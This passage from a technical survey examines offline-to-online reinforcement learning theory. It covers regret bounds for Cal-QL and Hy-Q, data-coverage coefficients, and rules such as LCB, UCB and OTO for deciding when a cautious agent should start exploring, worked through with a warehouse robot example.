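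The gap bound averages 0.05 + 10/√K per episode, so it never falls below 0.05. To get closer to the comparator, the agent needs data that cover the comparator's path. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, prove a related limit for learners that receive a pretrained Q-function but no offline data. They construct tasks in which this Q-function is within ζH of the optimal one for every state and action, where ζ can be any number below one half. If ε is below a small fixed fraction of ζH, any algorithm still needs on the order of H³d²/ε² episodes to bring its average shortfall down to ε, about as many as online learning from scratch. So in the worst case, an accurate pretrained Q-function doesn't speed up learning when the target shortfall is well below the Q-function's own error.

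Li and Zhang do find savings under a much stronger condition. Every pretrained value must be either exactly right or wrong by at least β, and at each step, every policy's probability of meeting a wrong one must be at most ρ. The √K term in their algorithm's regret is then smaller by a factor of √ρ, a tenfold reduction for ρ = 0.01, but the regret also includes a term proportional to 1/β. In a small simulated task built to suit the theory, using the pretrained values cut total regret by 15.6% compared with a standard online algorithm. Few trained networks will have values that are exactly right, but the proof depends on this assumption.

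### The reference policy as comparator

If the comparator is the reference policy, the gap is zero and the regret bound is 10√K for any value of C. Average regret per episode is then at most 0.1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.01 after a million.

Like the regret bounds discussed earlier, this one allows complete failures. At K = 10,000, up to 1,000 episodes could each lose 1. Even if the bound also held at every earlier point, the agent could fail in each of its first 100 episodes, because 10√100 = 100. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the drop in performance that Cal-QL is supposed to prevent.

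The floor applies to the agent's value estimate, which can be wrong. A robot that values a route at 0.50 may get no reward from taking it. The theorem relies on the agent making such mistakes and collecting data that correct them. Preventing them would require a constraint on each stage of learning, and neither Cal-QL nor Hy-Q has one.

### Which comparators the assumption allows

The theorem is meant to hold for any comparator, but one of its assumptions seems to exclude almost all of them. Nakamoto and colleagues assume that the list of candidates contains the comparator's Q-function and every candidate's regression target, and that no candidate lies above the comparator's Q-function.

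By the second condition, the regression target for the comparator's own Q-function is also on the list, so by the third condition it can't be higher than that Q-function. It can't be lower either, because the target uses the value of the best action in the next state, while the Q-function uses the value of the comparator's action. The two must therefore be equal, which is possible only if the comparator already takes the best available action in every state it can reach after its first action.

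The old controller fails this test. At the junction, its trips are worth 0.50 on average, but the corridor is worth 0.80. One second earlier, its Q-value for driving on is −0.01 + 0.50 = 0.49, while the target is −0.01 + 0.80 = 0.79. So the theorem, read literally, doesn't cover the comparison an operator would care about most, between the agent and the old controller.

The proof never uses the condition that candidates lie below the comparator. The regression step requires only completeness, as in Hy-Q's theorem, and so does the direct argument. Dropping the condition makes the guarantee valid for any comparator again.

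It also removes pessimism from the theorem, because the analysed algorithm has no conservative term in its loss and pessimism entered only through the condition on the candidates. Nakamoto and colleagues argue that a pessimistic list is smaller, which can reduce C and the rank. They leave the connection between this condition and CQL's training loss to future work. For now, the theory supports the floor but gives no reason to think that holding the other estimates down reduces regret.

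### A floor that is too high

Everything so far assumes that the floor is correct. Suppose an error in the records puts the yard's floor at 0.85, although the yard is worth 0.30 and the corridor 0.80. The robot drives through the yard and earns 0.30. The regression lowers the estimate, but clipping raises it back to 0.85, so the robot chooses the yard on every later trip. It earns 0.50 less per trip than it would in the corridor, a loss of 5,000 over 10,000 trips. When the floor is above the target, clipping creates Bellman errors that more data cannot remove.

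Smaller errors can add up in the same way. Li and Zhang analyse pretrained values that differ by up to τ from values that meet their condition, and find an extra regret term on the order of HKτ. With H = 2 and τ = 0.05, HKτ is 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, the same as the overestimation term in the example above. After a million episodes it is 100,000, ten times the overestimation term at that point.

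An algorithm can avoid the worst of this if it can override the pretrained values using its own experience. Li and Zhang's algorithm computes a confidence interval for each Q-value from online data, and uses the pretrained value only if the whole interval lies within β/2 of it. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) studies predictions of the optimal Q-function. If the predictions meet a fairly weak condition, the regret bound depends only on the state-action pairs where they are grossly wrong, not on all pairs. If the predictions are arbitrary, regret still grows more slowly than K, which a fixed floor does not guarantee.

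Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study a similar problem, in which the offline data may be misleading because they come from a different environment, such as sales records for an older product. Their algorithm keeps two estimates of how the environment behaves, one from online data alone and one from all the data, and uses whichever is more reliable. Its regret bound is also the smaller of two expressions, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound for data with good coverage.

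The minimum in Zhang and Sinclair's bound limits regret however bad the offline data are, because one of its expressions is the regret of purely online learning, which grows as √K. Cal-QL's minimum lacks this protection, since one of its bounds is small only if coverage is good and the other only if the reference policy is good. If the data miss the comparator's path entirely and the reference policy is worse than the comparator by 0.5, the bound is more than half of K, and the agent may never catch up with the comparator.

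### From the analysed algorithm to the neural one

The Cal-QL that people run differs from the one in the theorem in almost every part.

| | Analysed algorithm | Neural version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All Q-values at zero | Q-function and policy from offline training |
| Learning | Exact regression over a finite list after each episode | Small gradient steps on samples of the data |
| Policy | Always the highest Q-value | A separate network with some randomness |
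| Pessimism | An assumption about the candidates | A term in the loss |
| Floor | Raises every estimate to the true Q_ref | Stops the downward push below a recorded return |

The analysed algorithm has no offline training stage. It starts with all Q-values at zero, so its first policy picks actions arbitrarily, and it first uses the offline data in the regression that follows. The theorem therefore covers learning with offline data and a floor, and it can't show that starting from a pretrained agent reduces regret.

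The neural floor is also less strict, because new rewards can still pull an estimate below it. If the yard's floor were wrongly 0.85, the neural agent could learn from its poor trips that the yard is worth only 0.30. This may help explain why Nakamoto and colleagues saw little effect when they replaced the recorded returns with a network's predictions. But a floor that new rewards can override can't guarantee that the estimate stays above the reference policy's value, as the gap bound requires.

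Both theorems also require the agent to keep its offline data and to have as many offline transitions as online ones at each step. Song and colleagues stress this because the growing online data would otherwise outweigh the offline data and let errors return on the comparator's path. In the scaling example, the coverage part of the regret is 949 after 10,000 episodes with 10,000 offline transitions per step. With only 100 offline transitions per step, it would be 9,487, almost the largest possible loss. The guarantee doesn't extend to methods such as WSRL that drop the offline data.

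The experiments offer limited support for the theory. Nakamoto and colleagues ran a neural version of Hy-Q on their eleven tasks, where its average regret was 0.82, against 0.22 for Cal-QL. Hy-Q did better on only one task, moving a ball with the robot hand, where its regret was 0.30 against 0.43. But Hy-Q started without any pretraining, and on most tasks it learned little or nothing. The two methods differ in their starting agent, pessimism and floor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in regret is due to the floor.

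## How much must the reference policy's data cover?

The regret bounds for Hy-Q and Cal-QL both contain a number C that grows as the offline data cover the comparator policy less well. Much of the other theory uses a simpler measure, which compares how often two policies take a given action in a given state.

At the packing stations, the old controller made 90% of its deliveries to A, 9% to B and 1% to C. A policy that always went to C would make that choice 100 times as often, so only ten of the 1,000 logged deliveries tell us anything about it. For a policy that always went to A, the ratio is 1.1. In a task with several steps, the density-ratio coefficient is the largest such ratio anywhere on the policy's path:

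C(π) = the maximum, over steps h, states s and actions a, of [dₕ(s, a) under π] / [dₕ(s, a) under the reference policy]

Here dₕ(s, a) is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. Zero divided by zero counts as zero, so state-action pairs that π never visits don't affect the coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if π is the reference policy, and infinite if at some step π can visit a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits at that step.

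Differences between the old controller's choices and the comparator's can compound over a trip. Suppose the comparator makes ten left-or-right turns, and the old controller turns the same way half the time at each one. If every sequence of turns leads to a different place, the old controller completes the comparator's path on average once in 1,024 trips, and the coefficient is 1,024. If the two branches rejoin after every turn, the coefficient is only 2.

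*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) writes C* for the coefficient of the best policy, and contrasts it with the maximum over all policies. Covering all policies is a severe demand because the logs would have to include every mistake a robot can make, such as driving into the shelves. A single comparator policy needs only data along its path. With partial coverage, the data follow that path only up to a certain step, for example from the shelves to the junction.

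### When a route missing from the logs is still covered

The C in the Hy-Q theorem comes from a different measure, which Song and colleagues call the Bellman error transfer coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all candidates, of a candidate's Bellman errors on the comparator's path to its Bellman errors on the offline data.

Suppose the robot knows how long each route takes but not the penalty per second, w, so every candidate has the form 1 − w × seconds. The true w is 0.01. The logs contain only trips through the long aisle, which take 20 seconds. The comparator takes the narrow aisle, which takes 10 seconds and, for now, is always clear. The density-ratio coefficient is therefore 1/0, or infinity.

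A candidate with w = 0.02 values the long aisle at 0.60 instead of 0.80, and the narrow one at 0.80 instead of 0.90. Its error is 0.20 on the data and 0.10 on the comparator's path, a ratio of 0.5. Every candidate with too high a w has the same ratio, and those with too low a w have a negative ratio. The transfer coefficient is therefore 0.5. Data from the long aisle determine the penalty per second, which also determines the value of the narrow aisle.

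If pallets sometimes block the narrow aisle and we add candidates with a separate penalty for that aisle, one of them can fit the logs perfectly and still be wrong about the narrow aisle, so the coefficient becomes infinite. It was finite before because we assumed that a single number describes both aisles, and calculating the coefficient doesn't test that assumption.

### Learning from the reference policy alone

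Xie and colleagues ask how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best one, if it can run the reference policy at will. There are S states, A actions and H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The simplest plan is to run only the reference policy and then learn offline from the results. Their algorithm, PEVI-ADV, is a form of pessimistic value iteration that uses a third of the data to learn a rough value function and the rest to refine it. Its penalties also shrink where outcomes vary little. Together, these changes save a factor of H² over a plainer version. With high probability, it succeeds within about

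H³SC*/ε² episodes

up to constants and logarithms, provided that ε is at most H^(−2.5). A good online algorithm that ignores the reference policy needs about H³SA/ε².

One might hope to beat both by exploring with the reference policy as a guide. But Xie and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method needs at least on the order of

H³S × min(C*, A)/ε² episodes

for ε up to 1/12 and C* of at least 2. Their hard tasks amount to HS separate guessing games with A actions each. The best action is always among the first min(C*, A), and the reference policy picks evenly among these. It therefore shows where to look but not which action is best, and the learner still has to try them all.

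The table takes A = 20, H = 5, S = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Episodes needed | C* = 3 | C* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only, then offline learning | 375 million | 6.25 billion |
| Online learning from scratch | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Lower bound for any method | 375 million | 2.5 billion |

No warehouse will run 375 million trips, so only the relative episode counts matter. Running the reference policy takes 15% as many episodes as exploring from scratch when C* = 3, and two and a half times as many when C* = 50.

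These figures count only episodes, not what happens in them. While the old controller collects the data, the warehouse loses nothing relative to the reference policy. With C* = 3, the fastest method in the worst case also involves no risky exploration. If C* is 50, an operator might still prefer the slower method, because the extra trips go no worse than they do under current practice, although they delay any improvement.

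However, C* is finite only if the reference policy has some chance of taking the best action in each state on the best path. For a deterministic controller, C* is therefore infinite unless the controller is already optimal on that path, and collecting more data from it does not change this.

Good coverage also helps only a learner that has the data. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies learners that start with no data, in environments where a dataset with good coverage could exist. The existence of data that cover a single good policy does not make online learning efficient, because even in the hardest environment the best policy's own trajectories cover that policy.

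### When the data cover only part of the path

Suppose a trip has ten steps, and the old controller covers the best route for the first eight with a coefficient of 3. Its data are useless for the last two steps, which take place in the packing hall. Acting at random there would eventually cover everything, but with 20 actions available at each step, the coefficient could reach 3 × 20² = 1,200.

Xie and colleagues propose a hybrid algorithm, HOOVI, for this case. The old controller first drives the robot to the packing hall, where an optimistic algorithm explores the last two steps and produces cautious estimates of their value. The old controller then repeats the first eight steps to collect data, and PEVI-ADV learns them offline, using those estimates as the value of arriving. If coverage lasts until step h with coefficient C, and ε is small enough, this takes about

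[ H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC² ] / ε² episodes

In units of S/ε², HOOVI's bound for the example is 3,840, compared with 20,000 for online learning from scratch and up to 1.2 million for random actions in the hall. But if coverage ended after five steps, HOOVI's bound would rise to 24,000, and starting from scratch would have the better guarantee. The hybrid helps when the uncovered part is short. It also confines exploration to that part, but the robot still tries unknown actions there, in a packing hall that may be full of people.

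Gaps in the data need not come at the end of a path. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed dataset of any kind and count only the online episodes. Their analysis assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features and that some policy can explore every direction of those features. The algorithm, FTPEDEL, begins with a large set of policies, estimates their values, discards those that are clearly too poor, and repeats with half the tolerance. In each round it gathers data only where the remaining policies go and the logs are thin. The amount it needs at each step of the episode is the smallest number of online episodes for which, with the best possible exploration, every policy satisfies

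remaining uncertainty about the policy ≤ max(its shortfall, ε)² / β

where β is about dH⁵ times logarithms. The total also includes a cost for learning how to explore, which grows as 1/ε^(8/5).

The uncertainty about a packing station is one divided by its number of deliveries. Let the true averages be 0.60, 0.55 and 0.80, with ε = 0.05 and β = 2 to keep the numbers small.

| Station | Shortfall | Deliveries required | In the logs | Still to make |
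|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 50 | 900 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 32 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 800 | 10 | 790 |

The logs already rule out A and B, so all new deliveries go to C. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that this measure is the right one in the worst case, up to factors of H and lower-order terms. They also construct a task in which combining logs with exploration works better than using either alone. In one room, the best action is hard to identify, but the logs contain enough data to identify it. A few tries would be enough to find the best action in another room, but the logs contain only one of the three actions there. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, an agent with only the logs may lose 0.1 per episode, and an agent without them needs 10,000 online episodes, compared with about 1,600 for FTPEDEL, which uses both.

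This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Xie and colleagues, because they include the reference policy's episodes in the total, while Wagenmaker and Pacchiano leave out the logged data. Counting only new trips makes sense for a warehouse that already has years of logs. But FTPEDEL has to go through a list of policies that is usually far too long for a computer, and its guarantee doesn't limit losses during exploration.

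### Data for a good final policy and data for low regret

The best logs for finding a good policy can be nearly useless for keeping regret low. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, add offline data to an ordinary optimistic algorithm, which follows the policy with the highest upper confidence bound. At the end, it returns the policy with the highest lower bound. With N₀ offline and N₁ online episodes, a table of states and actions, and rewards of at most 1 per step, they prove with high probability that

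final shortfall ≤ √( H⁴SA / (N₀/C_best + N₁) )

regret ≤ N₁ × √( H⁴SA / (N₀/C_worse + N₁) )

up to constants and logarithms. Here a policy's coefficient is the square of the uncertainty about its value divided by the uncertainty about the reference policy's value, both from the offline data. C_best is the coefficient of the best policy, and C_worse is the largest among policies that fall noticeably short of it.

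Suppose a nearly perfect controller supplied 90,000 logged episodes, with C_best = 1 and C_worse = 900, and the agent then learns online for 10,000 episodes. The logs reduce the bound on the final shortfall to 32% of its value without them, but they reduce the bound on regret only to 99.5%. If a broader controller had supplied the logs and both coefficients were 3, both bounds would be 50% of their values without the logs.

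In a small simulated task with five states and ten actions, Huang and colleagues found that logs from the optimal policy led to slightly higher regret than no logs at all. The optimistic algorithm explored the actions missing from the logs, which were mostly bad. Logs from worse policies reduced regret.

Huang and colleagues argue that an algorithm that must do well in every environment has to test alternatives to the optimal policy, because it can't know that the policy is optimal. This testing causes regret that an agent copying the optimal policy would have avoided. They prove a matching lower bound for a hard case. An operator who only wants the agent to match the reference policy can avoid this testing, because the agent doesn't have to rule out anything better.

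*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) shows that, for an agent that sees only part of the state, data covering the best policy can replace deliberate exploration. If the coefficient is c and the agent will act for T steps, c²T offline samples are enough for regret on the order of √T/(1 − γ), plus terms for imperfect computation, where γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. With c = 3 and T = 10,000, that is 90,000 samples. Since √T is also the usual rate for online learning with exploration, the data remove the need to explore deliberately but don't improve the rate. A faster rate would require knowledge of the worse policies too.

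### Logs from a warehouse that has changed

Coverage of the old best route may be worthless if the packing station has moved. Zhang and Sinclair therefore measure coverage in every direction. They assume known rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in d known features, with unknown weights of length at most B. Their coverage measure, τ, is roughly the information that an average logged episode provides about the least-tested combination of features. Δ is a known limit on how far the weights have moved since the logs were made. With M offline and K online episodes, and up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most the smaller of

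BH²d√K

and the same expression multiplied by

[ 1 + (H²√d × Δ/B) × √(M/τ) ] × √log( 1 + H³K/(τM) )

The multiplier measures how much the logs improve the guarantee. With H = 3, d = 5, B = 10, K = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and 100 million logged episodes, it is 0.16 if nothing has changed, 0.27 if the weights have moved by 0.00001, and 1.2 if they have moved by 0.0001. In the last case, the guarantee is no better than without the logs. Collecting more of the same logs hardly helps then, because they only give a more precise estimate of the old environment.

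### A high floor or wide knowledge

A good reference policy sets a high floor, but it rarely departs from its usual behaviour, so its logs contain little data about anything else. A policy that explores widely produces more useful logs but sets a low floor. The two bounds in Cal-QL's regret theorem reflect this trade-off.

Suppose the warehouse has four routes. The corridor is worth 0.80, the dock 0.55, the yard 0.30, and the narrow aisle, which is always clear in this example, 0.90. A careful controller takes the corridor on 97% of its trips and each of the other routes on 1%. A broad controller takes all four equally often.

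| Source of the logs | Average value | C* | Trips before 100 go down the narrow aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful controller | 0.79 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Broad controller | 0.64 | 4 | 400 |
| Half from each | 0.72 | 7.7 | 769 |

The broad controller learns about the narrow aisle 25 times as fast, but it earns 0.16 less per trip, or about 62 less over its 400 trips. In a real warehouse, some of that loss might be damage.

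Pooling the logs gives much of the benefit of both. In an equal mixture, each policy's coefficient is at most twice what it would be with the better of the two sources alone. The floor can still be based on the careful controller's return, as long as the logs record which controller was driving. If they don't, a floor based on the pooled trips' average return of 0.72 loses about half of the careful controller's lead over the broad one.

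Song and colleagues tested mixed data on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare. Their datasets of 100,000 transitions came from an expert alone, from an expert and a random player in a ratio of four to one, or from both equally. Imitating the data worked reasonably well on the first two datasets but failed completely on the third. CQL failed on all three. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for exploring this game. The mixed data still contained the expert's path, and Hy-Q could use it without imitating every recorded action.

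Logs from a system that was itself learning tend to cover fewer actions over time, because the system gradually stops trying poor ones. Zhang and Sinclair show that such logs can remain useful if the actions were close in value, since the system then kept trying all of them. But the system drops the worst actions first, and these are often the actions a new agent most needs to know about.

Broad data don't guarantee a smooth start either, as de Lara and Shkurti's tests with ever larger datasets showed.

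### Checking coverage before deployment

The logs alone are not enough to compute C* or the transfer coefficient. C* depends on the best policy, which the agent is trying to find, and the transfer coefficient depends on the true Bellman errors.

An operator who has the old controller's software can easily compare its action probabilities with those of a particular new policy in every logged state. If the new policy often does something that the old controller almost never did, coverage is poor. Steier recommends estimating density ratios, or scores for how unusual a combination of features is in the data, and holding back the new policy if the results are bad. These estimates are weakest where they matter most, because estimating how often the robot will reach a place requires knowing where its earlier actions lead, and the logs may not show that.

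The definition of coverage can fail when the logs are incomplete. For example, security-camera footage shows where a robot was but not which commands it received. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (Song, Bagnell and Singh, 2024) gives evidence that when data contain only states, covering a good policy may not be enough for efficient learning. The paper's algorithm also requires data that some policy the agent could follow, or a mixture of such policies, could have produced.

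The reference policy's data may be enough for an agent to choose the best option but not for an operator to verify that choice. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano consider an option worth 1 and several others worth 1 − 3ε, with plenty of data on the best option and none on the others. A pessimistic agent chooses correctly, but it can't show that its choice is within ε of the best. To do so with an error probability of δ, it needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² tries of every other option. With 20 stations, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 35,000 deliveries to worse stations, each losing 0.15, for a total loss of more than 5,000.

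Most operators only want to know whether the new policy is at least about as good as the old one, which doesn't require that proof. They can sometimes find this out from the logs without any exploration. In the packing-station example, the lower confidence bound for always going to A was 0.54, and the old controller averaged about 0.60. An operator could switch if they could accept a loss of 0.10 per delivery, but would have to keep the old controller running and wait for more data if they could accept no loss.

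## When should a cautious agent begin to explore?

At the packing stations, the pessimistic robot always delivers to A. Each delivery makes the estimate for A more precise but adds nothing to the ten records for C, so if C is better, the robot will never learn this.

An optimistic robot goes straight to C. Over 10,000 deliveries, a few dozen trips to a poor station do little harm, and exploring might reveal a better one. But if the robot has only one delivery left, it risks that delivery on a station it knows little about and can never use what it learns.

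Sentenac and colleagues study this choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and its picks don't affect later rewards. They compare the pessimistic rule, LCB (lower confidence bound), with the optimistic rule, UCB (upper confidence bound). The table gives worst-case regret bounds for both rules, ignoring constants and logarithms. T is the number of rounds, mᵢ the number of records for action i, and m the total number of records. The figures are for the packing stations, with T = 100,000 in the last column.

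| Rule and comparator | T = 1 | T = m | T much larger than m |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB against the best action | 1/√(min mᵢ) = 0.32 | √(Km) = 55 | √(KT) = 548 |
| LCB against the best action | 1/√(min mᵢ) = 0.32 | m/√(min mᵢ) = 316 | T/√(min mᵢ) = 31,623 |
| UCB against the reference policy | 1/√(min mᵢ) = 0.32 | at most √(Km) = 55 | at most √(KT) = 548 |
| LCB against the reference policy | at most Σ√mᵢ/m = 0.04 | at most Σ√mᵢ = 43 | at most TΣ√mᵢ/m = 4,265 |

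For a single delivery, the two rules are equally good against the best station, but the pessimist's bound against the old controller is about seven times lower. After 1,000 deliveries, the pessimist is far behind the best station, and its bound against the old controller is only slightly lower than the optimist's. The optimist's bound against the old controller becomes the lower of the two at about 1,650 deliveries, and after 100,000 the optimist has the better bound on both measures.

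The crossing point depends on the logs. If they cover all the stations equally, the optimistic agent's bounds are at least as good as the cautious agent's at every horizon. Operators also often don't know how long a system will stay in use, so choosing one rule in advance is risky.

### An exploration budget

OTO (offline-to-online), Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, switches between the two rules. It adapts an idea from conservative bandits, which limit how far a learner can fall below a known baseline. Suppose the robot knows how many deliveries it will make, δ is 0.01 as before, and the tuning parameter α is 0.5.

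1. Measure the uncertainty about the reference policy: β = (Σ√mᵢ/m) × √(2 log(K/δ)) = 0.144. This is twice the old controller's expected confidence width.
2. Set a benchmark, γ, slightly below the highest lower bound in the logs: γ = 0.544 − αβ = 0.544 − 0.072 = 0.472.
3. In each round, find the action U with the highest upper bound and the action L with the highest lower bound. Every action keeps the highest lower bound it has had so far.
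4. Compute the budget, which has three parts. For each past exploratory round, add the current lower bound of the action taken, minus γ. Then add the lower bound of U, minus γ. Finally, add αβ for every past pessimistic round and every round still to come after this one.
5. Take U if the budget is positive and L if it isn't, then update the bounds with the result.

The third part of the budget works because L's lower bound is always at least 0.544, which is αβ above the benchmark. OTO counts this surplus in advance for all future rounds, so it can explore at the start, when it has the most time to use the results.

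In the first round, U is station C, and the budget is

0.266 − 0.472 + 0.072 × (T − 1)

This is positive if the robot has four or more deliveries to make. With exactly four, the robot tries C once and makes the other three deliveries to A, whatever it earned at C.

The table shows the total reward from 100 deliveries in two cases, one where C is as good as its records suggest and one where those records were lucky. We assume that each new delivery earns exactly its station's true average, which is 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B.

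| | C is worth 0.80 | C is worth 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 60 | 59 |
| LCB | 60 | 60 |
| UCB | 80 | 47 |
| OTO | 80 | 54 |

If C is good, its lower bound passes the benchmark after 17 deliveries, and each further trip there adds to the budget. If C is poor, OTO goes there 25 times, runs out of budget and stays with A. UCB makes 39 deliveries to C and 61 to B, and never tries A, the best station, because the many records for A have made its upper bound the lowest of the three.

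When α = 0, the budget is never positive, so OTO is identical to LCB, while a large α makes it behave like UCB. Sentenac and colleagues found that α values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in their experiments. If the horizon is unknown, OTO starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles it each time the guessed rounds run out, which can make it explore more again.

### The two regret guarantees

The first guarantee compares OTO with the reference policy. With probability at least 1 − 2Tδ,

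regret against the reference policy after T rounds ≤ T × (1 + α) × β

For an unknown horizon, 1 + 2α replaces 1 + α.

The highest lower bound is at least the average of the lower bounds weighted by the reference policy's choices. That average is at least the reference policy's true value minus β, so a pessimistic round loses at most β. The benchmark is lower by αβ. The budget rule limits the exploratory rounds' total shortfall from the benchmark to at most αβ for each pessimistic round. Adding the losses from both kinds of round proves the result.

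In the example, the guarantee allows an average loss of 0.216 per delivery, although the old controller earns only about 0.60. If the true averages match the logs, a robot that always went to B, the worst station, would lose 0.05 per delivery and still satisfy the guarantee. A hundred times as many logs, in the same proportions, would reduce the allowed loss to 0.022.

With δ = 0.01, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.92 for four deliveries, but for 50 or more it guarantees nothing. The usual remedy is to set δ to 1/T², where T is the number of deliveries. For 100 deliveries, this raises the allowed loss to 0.29.

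Sentenac and colleagues state the bound for every round up to T, but when the horizon is known, their proof establishes it only for the last round. If the robot has 100 deliveries to make and C has a value of 0.35, the first delivery has an expected loss of 0.24, which already exceeds the bound of 0.216. The proof limits the loss after t rounds only to tβ + Tαβ, so the robot may use up the whole run's allowance near the start. The version for an unknown horizon satisfies its bound at every round, because the horizon it assumes is never more than twice the number of rounds played.

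The second guarantee compares OTO with the best action. With the same probability,

regret against the best action ≤ Σ Δᵢ × max(0, 4 log(K/δ)/Δᵢ² − mᵢ) + 12K log(K/δ)/(αβ) + K

where Δᵢ is the difference in value between the best action and action i. The sum is the cost of ruling out poor actions, reduced by the records already in the logs, and the next term is the cost of keeping to the budget. For a fixed δ, neither grows with T.

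If the true averages match the logs, the bound is 69 + 2,851 + 3 = 2,923. No delivery can lose more than 0.25, so the bound is uninformative for the first 11,700 deliveries. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces the allowed loss relative to the old controller to 0.158 per delivery, but multiplies the extra loss from the budget by five.

### Tests on simulated choices and advertisements

OTO did better in simulations than these bounds suggest. Sentenac and colleagues used 20 actions, 10 with 200 records each and 10 with none. When the recorded actions were the best ones, OTO explored briefly and then switched to LCB for good. When the best action was missing from the logs, OTO again switched to LCB over a horizon of 200 rounds, where LCB was doing better than UCB. Over 2,000 rounds, UCB was far better, and OTO followed it throughout.

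In another simulation, a company chose between programs that predict which advertisements people will click. The logs contained only the advertisements that the program already in use had selected. The new program that looked best on these logs was much worse than the old one on an unbiased sample, and choosing it did worse than using LCB, UCB or OTO in every test. When one of the new programs was better than the old one, LCB earned more than UCB over 3,000 rounds, but UCB earned more over 300,000. OTO came close to the better of the two in both cases.

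### When actions change what comes next

Both of OTO's guarantees apply only to bandits. A delivery to C has no effect on the robot's next choice of station, but a turn into the narrow aisle could leave it stuck behind a pallet, in a state the old controller never recorded. The budget would have to include all the consequences of the turn. Treating each complete policy as a single action is usually impractical because there are far too many policies. Sentenac and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to reinforcement learning but leave that to future work.

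*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) addresses the number of actions but not changing states. It assumes that an action's expected reward is linear in d known features, so observing one action's reward also gives information about others. The paper's algorithm is LinOtO, whose guarantee relative to the reference policy depends on d instead of the number of actions.

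LinOtO also has a stricter budget that does not count future rounds, so the robot has to build up a surplus before it can explore. With the packing-station numbers, the robot would take the first three deliveries to A and the fourth to C under a budget of this kind. The stricter budget keeps the total expected reward above the benchmark at every round, with high probability.

Chandak and colleagues tested LinOtO with 100 actions, 20 features and 100 logged records of poor actions. Over 1,000 rounds, it stayed close to the pessimistic rule. Over 8,000 rounds, it eventually learned about as well as the optimistic rule. When the logs included the best action, pure pessimism did best. Each result is an average of only five runs.

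For tasks with several steps, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose Thompson sampling. The agent draws one plausible version of the environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if that version were true. It therefore tries each policy about as often as it believes that policy to be the best. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, then up to constants and logarithms,

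average regret ≤ √(d³H³) × [ √(N/C + T) − √(N/C) ]

where N is the amount of offline data, C measures how poorly the data cover the policies that might be best, H is the number of steps in an episode, and T is the number of online steps. If N/C is 10,000, the part in square brackets is 0.005 after one step and 905 after a million. Without offline data it would be 1 and 1,000. The logs therefore help greatly at first, and the agent still explores enough to learn the best policy.

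However, this is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible, so it doesn't rule out a large loss in the real one. Suppose rewards at the packing stations are either 0 or 1, and the robot considers all average rewards equally likely before seeing the logs. Given the logs, C then has a probability of about 0.87 of being the best station, so Thompson sampling would send the first delivery there with that probability, which is nearly as bold as UCB.

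Hu and colleagues also tried shifting gradually from pessimism to optimism in a simple bandit. This performed badly with every schedule they used, so a smooth transition is not enough by itself.

### Keeping several policies in reserve

How cautious an agent should be depends partly on the length of the deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* suggests that it also depends on whether the task has changed since the logs were made. The researchers used the offline data to train a model of the environment, a set of neural networks that predict the next state and reward. They then trained an optimistic policy to maximise the predicted reward and a pessimistic policy to stay where the model's predictions were most certain. Optimism here means ignoring uncertainty, unlike in UCB, which favours uncertain actions.

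Each policy then had 100,000 steps of online fine-tuning, either on the original task or on one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and a different reward. The data came either from a random policy or from the training records of a partly trained agent. On the scale used here, 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

| Robot and data | Original task, optimistic | Original task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic |
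|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| Running, training records | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopping, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopping, training records | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |

The pessimistic policies did better than the optimistic ones on every original task and worse on every changed task, though one of the differences is tiny. The changes were meant to make the tasks harder, yet the optimistic policies scored higher on three of the four changed tasks than on the originals, so some of the pattern may be noise.

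HiP3 (Hierarchical Pareto Policy Pool) postpones the choice of how heavily to weigh uncertainty. Many methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward, and the designer has to fix its weight in advance. HiP3 instead treats predicted reward and certainty as separate goals and trains policies for five different balances between them. If a policy drifts from its intended balance, training improves whichever goal has fallen behind. Otherwise, training looks for changes that harm neither goal. HiP3 then shifts the five balances slightly to produce more policies, up to a pool of 100.

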